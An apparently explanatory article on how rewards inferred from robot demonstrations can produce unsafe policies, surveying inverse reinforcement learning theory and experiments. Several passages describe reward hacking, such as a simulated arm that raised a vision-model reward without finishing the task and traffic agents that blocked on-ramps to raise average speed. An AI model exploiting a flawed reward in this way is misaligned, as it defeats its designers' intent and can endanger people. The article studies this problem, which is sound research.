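# Learning from demonstration with formal task specifications: why rewards inferred from demonstrations can make robots unsafe

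## How robots learn from demonstrations, and where a reward comes in

Learning from demonstration (LfD) is a way of teaching a robot a task by showing it what to do instead of coding the motions or the goal. A person steers the robot through the task or performs it on camera, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. Some of these algorithms copy what the demonstrator did. Others first infer a reward function, which represents the demonstrator's goal as numerical scores, and then train the robot to maximize that reward.

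In *Learning Performance Graphs From Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) warn that under the second approach, unless something evaluates the demonstrated behaviour, a robot may infer incorrect reward functions, which may lead to "undesirable or unsafe control policies". They use this warning to motivate a method, and their experiments mostly test how well the method works, so the warning needs separate support. It also involves two separate steps, since unevaluated demonstrations don't always produce a wrong reward, and a wrong reward doesn't always produce a bad policy.

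Engineers usually describe a robot's job, such as carrying bins from a warehouse loading dock to a packing station, as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the robot can be in. For the MiR100, an industrial mobile robot that Puranic and colleagues used in simulation, a state is a list of 20 numbers: the distance and direction of the goal, the robot's forward and turning speeds, and 16 readings from a laser scanner that detects obstacles. An MDP also has a set of actions, such as speeding up or turning left, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Probabilities are needed because wheels slip and people step out from behind shelves, so the same command can have different results. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how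 the robot got there.

The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each step from one state to the next. Most versions add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, is the search for a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. Suppose the robot moves one floor square per step, a delivery has a reward of 100, and γ is 0.95. A route that delivers on the sixth move is worth 100 × 0.95⁵, or 77.4, while one that delivers on the tenth is worth 100 × 0.95⁹, or 63.0. The discount therefore favours the faster route, even though the reward for a delivery is the same whenever it happens.

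Puranic and colleagues define a demonstration as a finite sequence of states and actions. It records where the robot was, what it did and where it was next, but it doesn't include a reward.

*Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations* (Puranic, 2024) lists three main ways to record demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person drives the robot with a joystick or other controller. In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the robot's arm through the motion by hand. Both methods record the robot's own states and actions. The third method is to record video of a human doing the task, but then the robot must also match the human's body to its own joints and motors. Teleoperation has long been among the most common methods, but *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that it ties up a robot and a person for every hour of data and that the operator often can't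 feel what the gripper is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up useful for training.

Demonstrations don't have to be good or come from a human. Puranic and colleagues collected 30 for the simulated MiR100 by recording another learning agent at different stages of its training, and half of them ended in a collision or failed to reach the goal in time.

### Three uses of a demonstration

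The simplest way to learn from a recording is to copy its actions. Behavioural cloning treats every moment of the recording as a training example. The model receives the camera images and joint positions and predicts the next action, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to shrink the gap between its prediction and what the demonstrator did. This method uses no reward, so the warning from Puranic and colleagues about wrong rewards does not apply to it. But a demonstration, as Puranic points out, shows only one starting position and one sequence of disturbances, and a policy derived from it may act unsafely when either changes.

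Most large robot policies in 2026 learn mainly by copying demonstrations. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys the dominant kind, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It gives supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default way to adapt such a model. The model π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024, and the model that Xiaomi's robotics group describes in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of people working with hand-held grippers. One exception to copying is the competition entry described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which gives 14 simulated tasks to an agent built on the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. The agent could solve some tasks that the learned robot policy could not. Rewards are also being used again at the end of training. Kadam and Parsa report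 that reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts has recently become practical at scale. On the hardest task in one such project, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. This kind of training needs a way to score the robot's attempts, so the accuracy of those scores matters a good deal.

The warning concerns inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. Apprenticeship learning then trains a policy on the inferred reward, usually alternating between improving the reward and improving the policy. Learning a goal is more useful than learning a list of motions when the robot's surroundings change. If someone moves a shelf, a robot that has learned that arriving at the packing station earns a high reward can find a new route, while a robot that has learned a sequence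 of turns may drive into the shelf.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations usually requires repeated rounds of policy training and tens to hundreds of expert trajectories, according to *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026). Many different rewards also fit the same demonstrations, so the algorithm has to choose among them using criteria that the demonstrations do not supply.

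Demonstrations can also supplement a reward that exists already. Say the warehouse robot's base reward, the one that defines the task, is 100 on delivery and nothing before. An untrained robot that wanders at random will hardly ever see it. Engineers therefore add a shaping reward, a bonus along the way, and demonstrations are a natural source for one: the robot earns a little extra for getting into states that the demonstrator passed through. (One form of bonus, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the optimal policies as they were. Others carry no such guarantee.)

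A related recent idea is the progress reward, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. Many of these models learn from the order of events in successful demonstrations, assuming that later moments are closer to completion. This assumption is useful but sometimes false, for instance when the demonstrator backs the robot up to let somebody pass. Another problem is that successful demonstrations contain no failures. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models built on expert demonstrations become unreliable on the clumsy and failed attempts that a robot mostly produces in training and has to learn from.

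### What a formal specification adds

All three uses lack an explicit statement of what must not happen. Forty recordings of a robot that stays out of a certain aisle do not contain the rule "stay out of that aisle", since the demonstrator may just have liked the wider route. Puranic lists the inability to specify safety conditions explicitly among the basic limits of learning from demonstrations. The proposed fix is to write the conditions in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "always keep one metre away from people" or "eventually reach the packing station". In the thesis, the specifications define "what to do" and the demonstrations show "how to do it".

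A program can check such a formula against a whole recording and score how well the recording meets it, so a demonstration that ends in a collision no longer counts as an example to follow. Puranic also separates hard specifications, mostly safety rules that must hold throughout, from soft ones about performance, such as arriving quickly. The method depends on the specifications being correct, which the thesis lists as an assumption.

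### When a wrong reward makes an unsafe policy

The problem Puranic and colleagues fear is called reward hacking, where the behaviour that maximises the reward is undesirable or unsafe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) say it happens when optimising a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, leads to poor performance as measured by the true reward.

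Gumbsch and colleagues give a clean example. They trained a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task and took the reward from a vision-language model, which looked at video of each attempt and returned a verdict of success or failure. The verdicts were often premature; the model would return "success" while the arm was still picking up the nut. As training went on, the reward climbed. The arm never once completed the task. This is good evidence for the second step of the warning, from wrong reward to bad policy, and no evidence for the first, because the faulty reward did not come from demonstrations. (Demonstrations were the cure. The researchers used a handful of them to correct the instruction given to the vision-language model.)

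*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to the case of an inferred reward. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the states and actions that some base policy produces. Optimising the proxy can break this correlation and produce a policy that does worse than the base policy by the true reward. If the demonstrator is treated as the base policy, the inferred reward may fit well on the states and actions in the demonstrations, but training may then lead the robot to others where it no longer fits.

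An incorrect reward may also do no harm. A reward is incorrect if it differs from the one the designer intends. A policy is unsafe if it violates a stated safety requirement, or does so with more than the allowed probability. The warehouse robot shows how a reward can be incorrect while the policy is safe. Suppose the six-move route crosses two squares of an aisle where people work, on the third and fourth moves, and the ten-move route goes around the aisle. The safety requirement is to stay out of the aisle. The designer intends a reward of 100 for a delivery and a penalty of 50 for each aisle square.

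| Reward the robot trains on | Value of the route through the aisle | Value of the route round it | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: delivery 100, aisle square −50 | −10.6 | 63.0 | Round |
| Inferred: delivery 100, aisle square −10 | 59.8 | 63.0 | Round |
| Inferred: delivery 100, aisle square −5 | 68.6 | 63.0 | Through the aisle |

Both inferred rewards badly understate the penalty for the aisle, one by a factor of five and the other by a factor of ten, but only the second makes the robot drive in among the workers instead of going round. The robot switches routes at a penalty of about 8.2 per square, but you can't tell from either reward alone which route it will take. You have to work out the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that an inferred reward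 used to compute an optimal policy only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

That is reassuring only if training reaches the optimum, which it often doesn't. Skalse, Howe and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, calling two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy has a lower true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true reward.

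The "safe" reward in the middle row of the table fails this stricter test. Staying parked at the dock earns 0. Driving through the aisle is worse than parking under the intended reward (−10.6 against 0) but better by 59.8 under the inferred one. So if a robot finds the aisle route halfway through training, its reward will rise sharply, and if the engineers stop training there, they will have an unsafe policy even though the reward's optimum is safe.

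Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, if policies may choose actions at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one assigns every policy the same value. They conclude that rewards from IRL are perhaps best treated as aids to learning a policy, not as specifications to optimise. Their definition is conservative, as they acknowledge, because it counts two rewards as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to encounter that pair.

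A policy can be undesirable without being unsafe. If the inferred reward put a penalty of 100 on some square that the long route has to cross, and kept the penalty of 50 on the aisle, the best policy would be to stay at the dock forever. That robot would be useless, but it would break no safety rule. Not every unsafe policy is catastrophic, either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. The result is worse than having no robot, which makes it detrimental in the paper's terms, but far from catastrophic.

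A correct reward can also produce an unsafe policy, because a large enough reward for delivery can outweigh the penalty for taking an unsafe route. Suppose the designer decides that urgent parcels are worth 1,000 and leaves the aisle penalty at 50. The route through the aisle is now worth 685.8 and the route around it 630.2, so the robot takes the aisle, even though its reward uses exactly the numbers the designer chose.

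## Why demonstrations do not settle what the reward is

Because a demonstration contains no reward, a robot that infers one has to reason backwards from what somebody did to what they wanted. That inference needs four premises:

1. The demonstrator acts optimally, or nearly so, for some reward.
2. The robot knows how behaviour depends on reward, including how often the demonstrator slips, how steeply they discount the future and what each action does.
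3. The features, meaning the quantities the reward may depend on, include everything the demonstrator cares about.
4. The recordings cover the situations that will matter later.

Poor coverage alone is enough to leave the reward open, even with a flawless demonstrator.

### Two rewards for one demonstration

In one example, a demonstrator starts four squares west of the packing station on an open warehouse floor and drives straight to it in four moves. The square two squares south of the station is in front of a staff door, and the safety requirement is to stay off that door square. As before, a delivery has a reward of 100 and γ is 0.95. One candidate reward, "reach the station", includes only this delivery reward. The other, "reach the station and avoid the door", adds a penalty of 50 for entering the door square.

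| Candidate reward | From the west, straight (4 moves) | From the south, over the door square (4 moves) | From the south, round it (6 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the station | 85.7 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| Reach the station and avoid the door | 85.7 | 38.2 | 77.4 |

When the robot starts from the west, both rewards rank the demonstrated route above every other, because it is the only four-move route and avoids the door square. Repeating the demonstration a hundred times would therefore not help tell the two rewards apart. But if the robot starts four squares south of the station, it crosses the door square under the first reward and goes around it under the second.

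The recording is consistent with any penalty for driving onto the door square, including zero, and also with a small bonus, such as 5. The robot goes around the square only if the penalty is above about 8.8.

A second demonstration, from the south, would help. But if the demonstrator is optimal and goes around the door square, this shows only that the penalty is above 8.8. A robot that infers a penalty of 9 will copy the detour for ordinary parcels but cut across the door square for a parcel worth 103.

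### How many rewards fit

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL inherently ill-posed, a difficulty known since the field began. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and found a great many.

Their condition is short. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is a₁. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a₁, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The value of following the demonstrator from each state is V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrator is optimal if no single change of action leads to better states on average, so P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state and for every a. Oh, in *Inverse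 Reinforcement Learning*, derives this step from the standard optimality equation; the reward of the current state drops out because it is the same whichever action comes next. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the demonstrator did. A constant reward also satisfies the condition if the task never ends. Any positive multiple of a solution is a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions.

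Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researchers, not the demonstrator. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two rewards that produce the same behaviour also produce recordings with the same distribution, so no estimator that uses only the recordings can distinguish them.

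### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to find the true reward. They assume this reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state and w is the list of unknown weights. In driving, the features might include whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane.

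A policy's feature expectations, μ, are its average discounted totals for each feature, and its value is w · μ, where w is the vector of feature weights. The warehouse example uses two features, "at the station" and "on the door square". The demonstrated route has totals of 0.857 and 0. Weights of (100, 0) and (100, −50) both give it a value of 85.7, because its total for the door square is 0.

If the robot's totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then its value is within ε of the demonstrator's for every set of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The robot can therefore perform about as well as the demonstrator without knowing the weights. The algorithm starts with a random policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until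 the margin is at most ε. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

Their guarantee has two gaps that matter for safety. First, it averages over the positions where the demonstrator's runs began, so it does not cover a robot that starts in the south when every demonstration started in the west. Second, if the true reward contains something that the features can't express, the robot's shortfall can grow in proportion to the largest missing term. Abbeel and Ng describe this as graceful degradation, which is accurate when the missing term is a slight preference between lanes. But if the engineers left out the feature "on the door square", the missing term is the whole penalty of 50, and no choice of weights can represent the need to go round that square.

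### What maximum entropy adds

Matching features is itself ambiguous, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, because many different policies collect the same totals. Their solution is to choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrator's totals and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible, which means the one with the highest entropy. When actions have predictable results, that distribution is

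P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where f is the path's feature totals, θ is the weights and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times likelier. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the demonstrator's totals with the model's. If real drivers make fewer hard left turns than the model predicts, the weight on hard left turns goes down, and so on until the totals match. (When actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.)

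This rules out the zero reward, under which every path would be equally likely. Someone who drives straight to the station twenty times in a row is clearly not choosing paths at random.

The method also predicts real behaviour fairly well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, describing each route by 22 features such as road type and turns. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. These trips had many different origins and destinations, which is much better coverage than one start in a warehouse. However, the test measures only prediction, and a model can predict routes well with weights that differ from the drivers' own.

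Maximum entropy gives only limited help with the door square. In principle, a demonstrator who sometimes errs would eventually cross it by mistake if crossing carried no penalty, so a lack of crossings is evidence of a penalty. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for noisy demonstrators with a fixed start and transition function, complete knowledge of the behaviour narrows the candidates to rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping or in places the demonstrator cannot reach.

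With these rewards, nobody could collect enough demonstrations to show whether the door square carries a penalty. Even if it carries none, the shortest route over it from the west takes eight moves and has a discounted value of 69.8, compared with 85.7 for the direct route. Under the formula, each such detour is about eight million times less likely than the direct route, so we would not expect to see one in the recordings either way. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the ratio would be about five, and a few dozen recordings without a detour would be some evidence of a penalty. But the algorithm infers large rewards precisely when the demonstrator never strays, so cleaner demonstrations reveal less about the squares they miss.

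The weight on the door square then depends on the algorithm's default. The fitting method that Ziebart and colleagues used tends to pull weights towards zero. Here, the learned reward would then be just "reach the station", and the robot would drive past the door.

### When ambiguity is harmless

There is a good reply to all this: the ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward has the same optimal policy.

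Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this reply is often right. They study three standard models of a demonstrator. The first is perfectly optimal. The second is "Boltzmann-rational", taking each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's long-run value. The third maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, much as in maximum-entropy IRL. For the second and third models, any two rewards that produce the same policy also rank all policies in the same order, provided the robot works in the demonstrator's environment. The result is weaker for a perfectly optimal demonstrator. Even if the robot sees every optimal action in every state, it can recover the optimal policies but usually not the ranking of the others, and that ranking matters if training stops early.

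These theorems assume that the robot observes the demonstrator's whole policy, including what the demonstrator would do in states that never came up. The robot would then already know what the demonstrator would do from the south, so starting there would cause no problem. Recordings that all begin in the west don't provide this knowledge, so the two warehouse rewards can both fit the recordings and still lead to different behavior from the south.

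Even when a robot has seen the whole policy, the reward it infers can lead to the wrong behaviour under new dynamics. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with a slippery floor, where the command "right" moves the robot straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for either diagonal. Both rewards reverse these signs for leftward moves and give 0 for moves straight up or down. Both average 1 for the command "right", so no behaviour on the slippery floor can distinguish them. On a dry floor the robot always moves straight, so the first reward makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

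A different discount factor can do the same. Suppose a route to the station passes a checkpoint, and the reward for reaching the checkpoint rises by 950 while the reward for the next move falls by 1,000. With γ at 0.95, these changes cancel exactly, so the demonstrator behaves as before. If engineers then train the robot with γ at 0.90, going by the checkpoint earns it a net 50 in extra reward. Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't remove the problem, because larger changes to the rewards will restore the gain.

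Skalse and Abate prove both points in general. They define a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way. Rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are at distance 1, the maximum. After any change in the dynamics, however small, some pair of rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well is at distance 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

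### When the robot has the wrong model of the demonstrator

A robot that misjudges the floor has much the same problem as one that has moved to a new floor. Skalse and Abate show that if the assumed dynamics or discount factor differ at all from the demonstrator's, none of the three standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5, a level at which they describe the rewards as nearly unrelated.

Other mistakes about how the demonstrator behaves do less damage. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality still learns a reward with the right optimal policies if, in every state, the demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others. Random slips of the joystick are therefore harmless, but if a nervous operator usually swings wide where there is nothing to avoid, the inferred reward will rate the wide route as better. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, this robot can be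 wrong only about the amount of noise in the demonstrator's choices. A robot that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the demonstrator behaves in any other way.

Even the choice between two reasonable noise models can change the inferred reward. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. If a driver with no preference takes each route a third of the time, fitting the action-by-action model will give the separate route a lower reward than the other two.

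*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a robot can't, in general, infer both a demonstrator's reward and their habits from behaviour alone, so it needs an assumption or other data about how people act. The same review reports that with continuous actions, tiny errors in the behaviour model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward's parameters. Skalse and Abate object, with good reason, to measuring error by parameters, since two rewards can have very different parameters and still rank every policy identically.

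Skalse and Abate's theorems show that no guarantee exists, which is weaker than showing that inference usually fails. Rewards like the checkpoint pair, with huge numbers that nearly cancel, are valid counterexamples, but an algorithm that favours small weights is unlikely to choose them. Another of their results is that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward, but they acknowledge that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a better behaviour model reduced the error.

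### Narrowing the candidates, or hedging between them

One remedy is to watch the demonstrator under different conditions. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity for noisy demonstrators. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm selects the conditions. It first cycles through the available environments, then requests demonstrations wherever they are expected to reveal the most about the reward.

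Villin and colleagues tested this on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they trained policies for 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the worst loss in true reward. When the training environments were uniformly diverse, the loss for IRL was 0.182 with demonstrations from a single environment, 0.032 when cycling through ten, and 0.029 when choosing environments actively from the start. Using varied environments therefore reduced the loss far more than choosing them actively did, although active choice helped more when some training environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual. Behavioural cloning from a single environment lost 0.151, less than IRL did with the same restriction. The usual argument for inferring a reward is that it transfers better than copied actions, but in this test it did so only when the demonstrations came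 from varied environments.

In a second test, the demonstrations took place in mazes, and the algorithm often selected mazes with no path to any goal. The simulated demonstrator wandered in these, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

Villin and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations reduce only part of the loss in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal. Their demonstrators were simulated and followed the assumed noise model exactly, so results would probably be worse with human operators.

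Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and plan for it. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) collect all the rewards that fit the data and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across them. If the demonstrator is optimal, a reward fits when the demonstrated policy does as well as possible under it from the recorded start, so their framework covers the warehouse case.

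With only the two warehouse rewards and the southern start, driving over the door square loses nothing under "reach the station" but 39.1 under "reach the station and avoid the door". Going round loses at most 8.4, so a robot that must commit to one route goes round. But Lazzati and Metelli also allow randomised policies. The best of these crosses the door square on about 18% of trips, which lowers the worst expected loss to 6.9.

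## How safe demonstrations can produce an unsafe policy

The robot that cuts across the door square exists only on paper, but Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, ran a similar case on a computer. Their world is a grid of 8 by 8 cells, some of them unsafe. An agent starts in the upper left corner and has to reach the lower right one. At each step it can stay put or move to an adjacent cell, but 20% of the time it moves at random instead. The true reward is highest in two cells and lowest in two others. The learner sees each cell as four numbers, which say how near the cell is to each of those four. (They are radial basis functions, which peak at one cell and fall off with squared distance from it.)

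The demonstrator follows the best policy for the true reward but still has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. Zhou and Li collected 10,000 demonstrations from this policy, and every one reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. They then ran Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning algorithm on these demonstrations. The inferred reward was high around the goal and nearly the same in the unsafe cells as in their neighbours. The policy trained on that reward has an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

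### Why the learned reward misses the hazard

Zhou and Li attribute unsafe policies to a lack of negative examples. People mostly demonstrate success because a failure may wreck the equipment, so the demonstrations don't show the learner that unsafe cells exist.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Abbeel and Ng's algorithm generates its own bad examples, the candidate policies it compares with the demonstrator. If a candidate goes through the hazard and the demonstrator doesn't, that difference would justify a penalty there. The four features aren't the cause either, because Zhou and Li's method, which also learns from unsafe paths that a verification program finds, recovered the hazard with them.

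A more likely cause is the algorithm's tolerance, ε, which is the gap in feature totals at which it stops. Zhou and Li set ε to 10. They use a discount factor of 0.99 in their experiments, so a feature that stays at 1 forever has a total of 100. An agent that reaches the goal and stays there builds up large totals for the features that peak nearby, and a candidate policy that never reaches the goal falls short by dozens. Crossing the hazard takes only a few steps, each of which adds at most 1 to any feature's total. If the grid world used these settings, a policy could cross unsafe cells on most of its runs and still count as a match.

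Zhou and Li don't test this explanation, but it fits the reward they got. It is also consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which limits how much total reward the robot loses. A few steps in a bad cell reduce the total reward only slightly, but a single such step violates a safety requirement.

### Where the unsafe runs went

At a failure rate of 24.6%, about 2,460 of 10,000 unfiltered 64-step runs should have entered an unsafe cell. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10¹²²⁶. Stopping each run at the goal would lower the expected number of failures, but almost certainly not to zero. Zhou and Li describe no filter, but their demonstrations were in effect selected for success.

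A robot that copied the demonstrator's policy perfectly would still enter an unsafe cell 24.6% of the time, and its training data would contain no sign of this. The other 58 percentage points in the result come from inferring a reward and training on it. The demonstrator would also count as unsafe if the limit were 20%, and Zhou and Li point out that someone may set or revise the limit after the robot has learned.

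They found the same pattern in two standard control problems, with 2,000 safe demonstrations each:

- **Cart-pole:** a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A run is unsafe if the pole tips more than 20° while the cart is more than 0.3 off centre on the same side. The learned policy had a 49.1% chance of this.
- **Mountain-car:** a car rocks back and forth in a valley to get up a hill, with a speed limit near both ends of the track. The learned policy had a 69.2% chance of speeding, because it raced up the left slope to store energy.

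The mountain-car figure is weaker evidence because the algorithm had not matched the demonstrator after 50 rounds. In both problems, Zhou and Li also computed the probabilities on a model they built from sampled data, not on the simulator.

Real robot datasets go through a similar selection. Imitation learning needs expert demonstrations, so the people who assemble public datasets filter out the failures (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026, *Position*). Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026, *RoboReward*) wanted to train a reward model on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot, but it contained so few failures that they had to create some. They paired videos of successes with instructions for a different task, and cut other videos short so that the task looked half done.

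The grid world shows that a clean set of recordings is poor evidence that the policy behind it is safe. A count of the runs the collectors threw out would be much better evidence, and easy to keep. The grid world can't be used to estimate the hidden failure rate in real datasets, because a human operator does not move at random 20% of the time and a modern reward model uses far more than four features.

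### Four routes to harm

Several different things can go wrong between a safe recording and an unsafe robot, and they need different remedies.

| Route | What goes wrong | Do more successful demonstrations help? |
|---|---|---|
| No negative examples | The learner can't tell a failure from a success that looks similar | No |
| Imperfect demonstrations taken as good | The learner treats mistakes and risky habits as intended | No, if they come from the same demonstrator |
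| States the data never cover | Circumstances put the robot somewhere no recording includes | Only if they start or lead somewhere new |
| A reward optimised beyond its data | Training seeks out behaviour that the reward overrates | Rarely, since few successes look like the overrated behaviour |

The best evidence on missing negative examples comes from Tian and colleagues. They took videos of real robots that human evaluators had scored, and checked how often three recent reward models ranked two attempts in the same order as the humans. Guessing would match the human order 50% of the time. The models' rankings matched it on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, and on 52% to 62% for tool use. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

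Tian and colleagues then gave one of these models examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt raised it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. They argue that the many accidents in the web footage vision-language models were trained on are no substitute, because such footage doesn't show which robot behaviours people would penalise. Cameras can't record force or touch, but the human evaluators could judge the attempts well without such data.

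Imperfect demonstrations are a different problem because the data itself contains bad behaviour labelled as good. Half of the MiR100 recordings that Puranic and colleagues collected were failures, and a method that assumes the demonstrator is an expert would learn from them as if they were good. Automatic filtering helps only to the extent that the filter is accurate. A filter built on the three models that Tian and colleagues tested would probably have kept the video of the lid and the bowl.

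States that the demonstrations don't cover can lead to harm even when the demonstrator is perfect and the robot isn't maximizing a reward. The warehouse robot that starts in the south is in such a state, and so is a robot that slips off the demonstrated path. A robot that only copies actions has the same problem, because a small error takes it somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where it makes a larger error.

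### When training searches for the reward's mistakes

The remaining route to an unsafe policy requires an optimiser that trains the policy on the inferred reward. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, explains why a score can be good enough for choosing training data and still fail as a training reward. Its errors average out when engineers use it to sort existing recordings, but a policy trained on it moves towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that does so by mistake. A single region of wrong scores can then spoil the result, even if it is rare in the data.

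*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, according to the summary in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026). Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy.

Suppose that one in a thousand of the warehouse robot's recorded steps is on the door square, and that the learned reward omits the penalty of 50 there but is correct everywhere else. Its average error over the recordings is only 0.05 per step, but a robot that starts in the south and trains on this reward drives over the door square and loses 39.1.

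Some guarantee is still possible if the data cover everything. Suppose each combination of state and action makes up at least a fraction d of the data, and the average error is ε. The error on any one combination is then at most ε/d, and the regret is at most

2ε / (d(1 − γ)).

If d is 0.001 and γ is 0.95, the average error must be below 0.000025 to keep the regret below 1. If some combination never appears in the data, d is zero and the bound no longer limits the regret.

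*Correlated Proxies* offers a bound that does not need full coverage, provided the new policy stays close to the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's states and actions. Measure each reward in units of its own standard deviation there. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. For example, it equals 1 if the new policy visits some state-action pairs twice as often as the base policy and never visits the rest. In that case, if r is 0.9, the deduction is about 0.44, so the true reward is guaranteed to rise only if the proxy rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations.

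The theorem requires that the new policy never take an action in a state where the base policy never took it. A robot on a door square that no demonstrator has entered breaks this condition. Staying close to the base policy also preserves its faults, so a robot that stayed close to Zhou and Li's demonstrator could keep much of the demonstrator's 24.6% failure rate.

The same paper includes a driving example, though with a hand-written reward. In a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which rises as commutes get shorter when people drive normally. When trained on speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to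 −57,380. With a penalty for straying from the base policy, it rose to −1,150.

### Robots that exploited a learned reward

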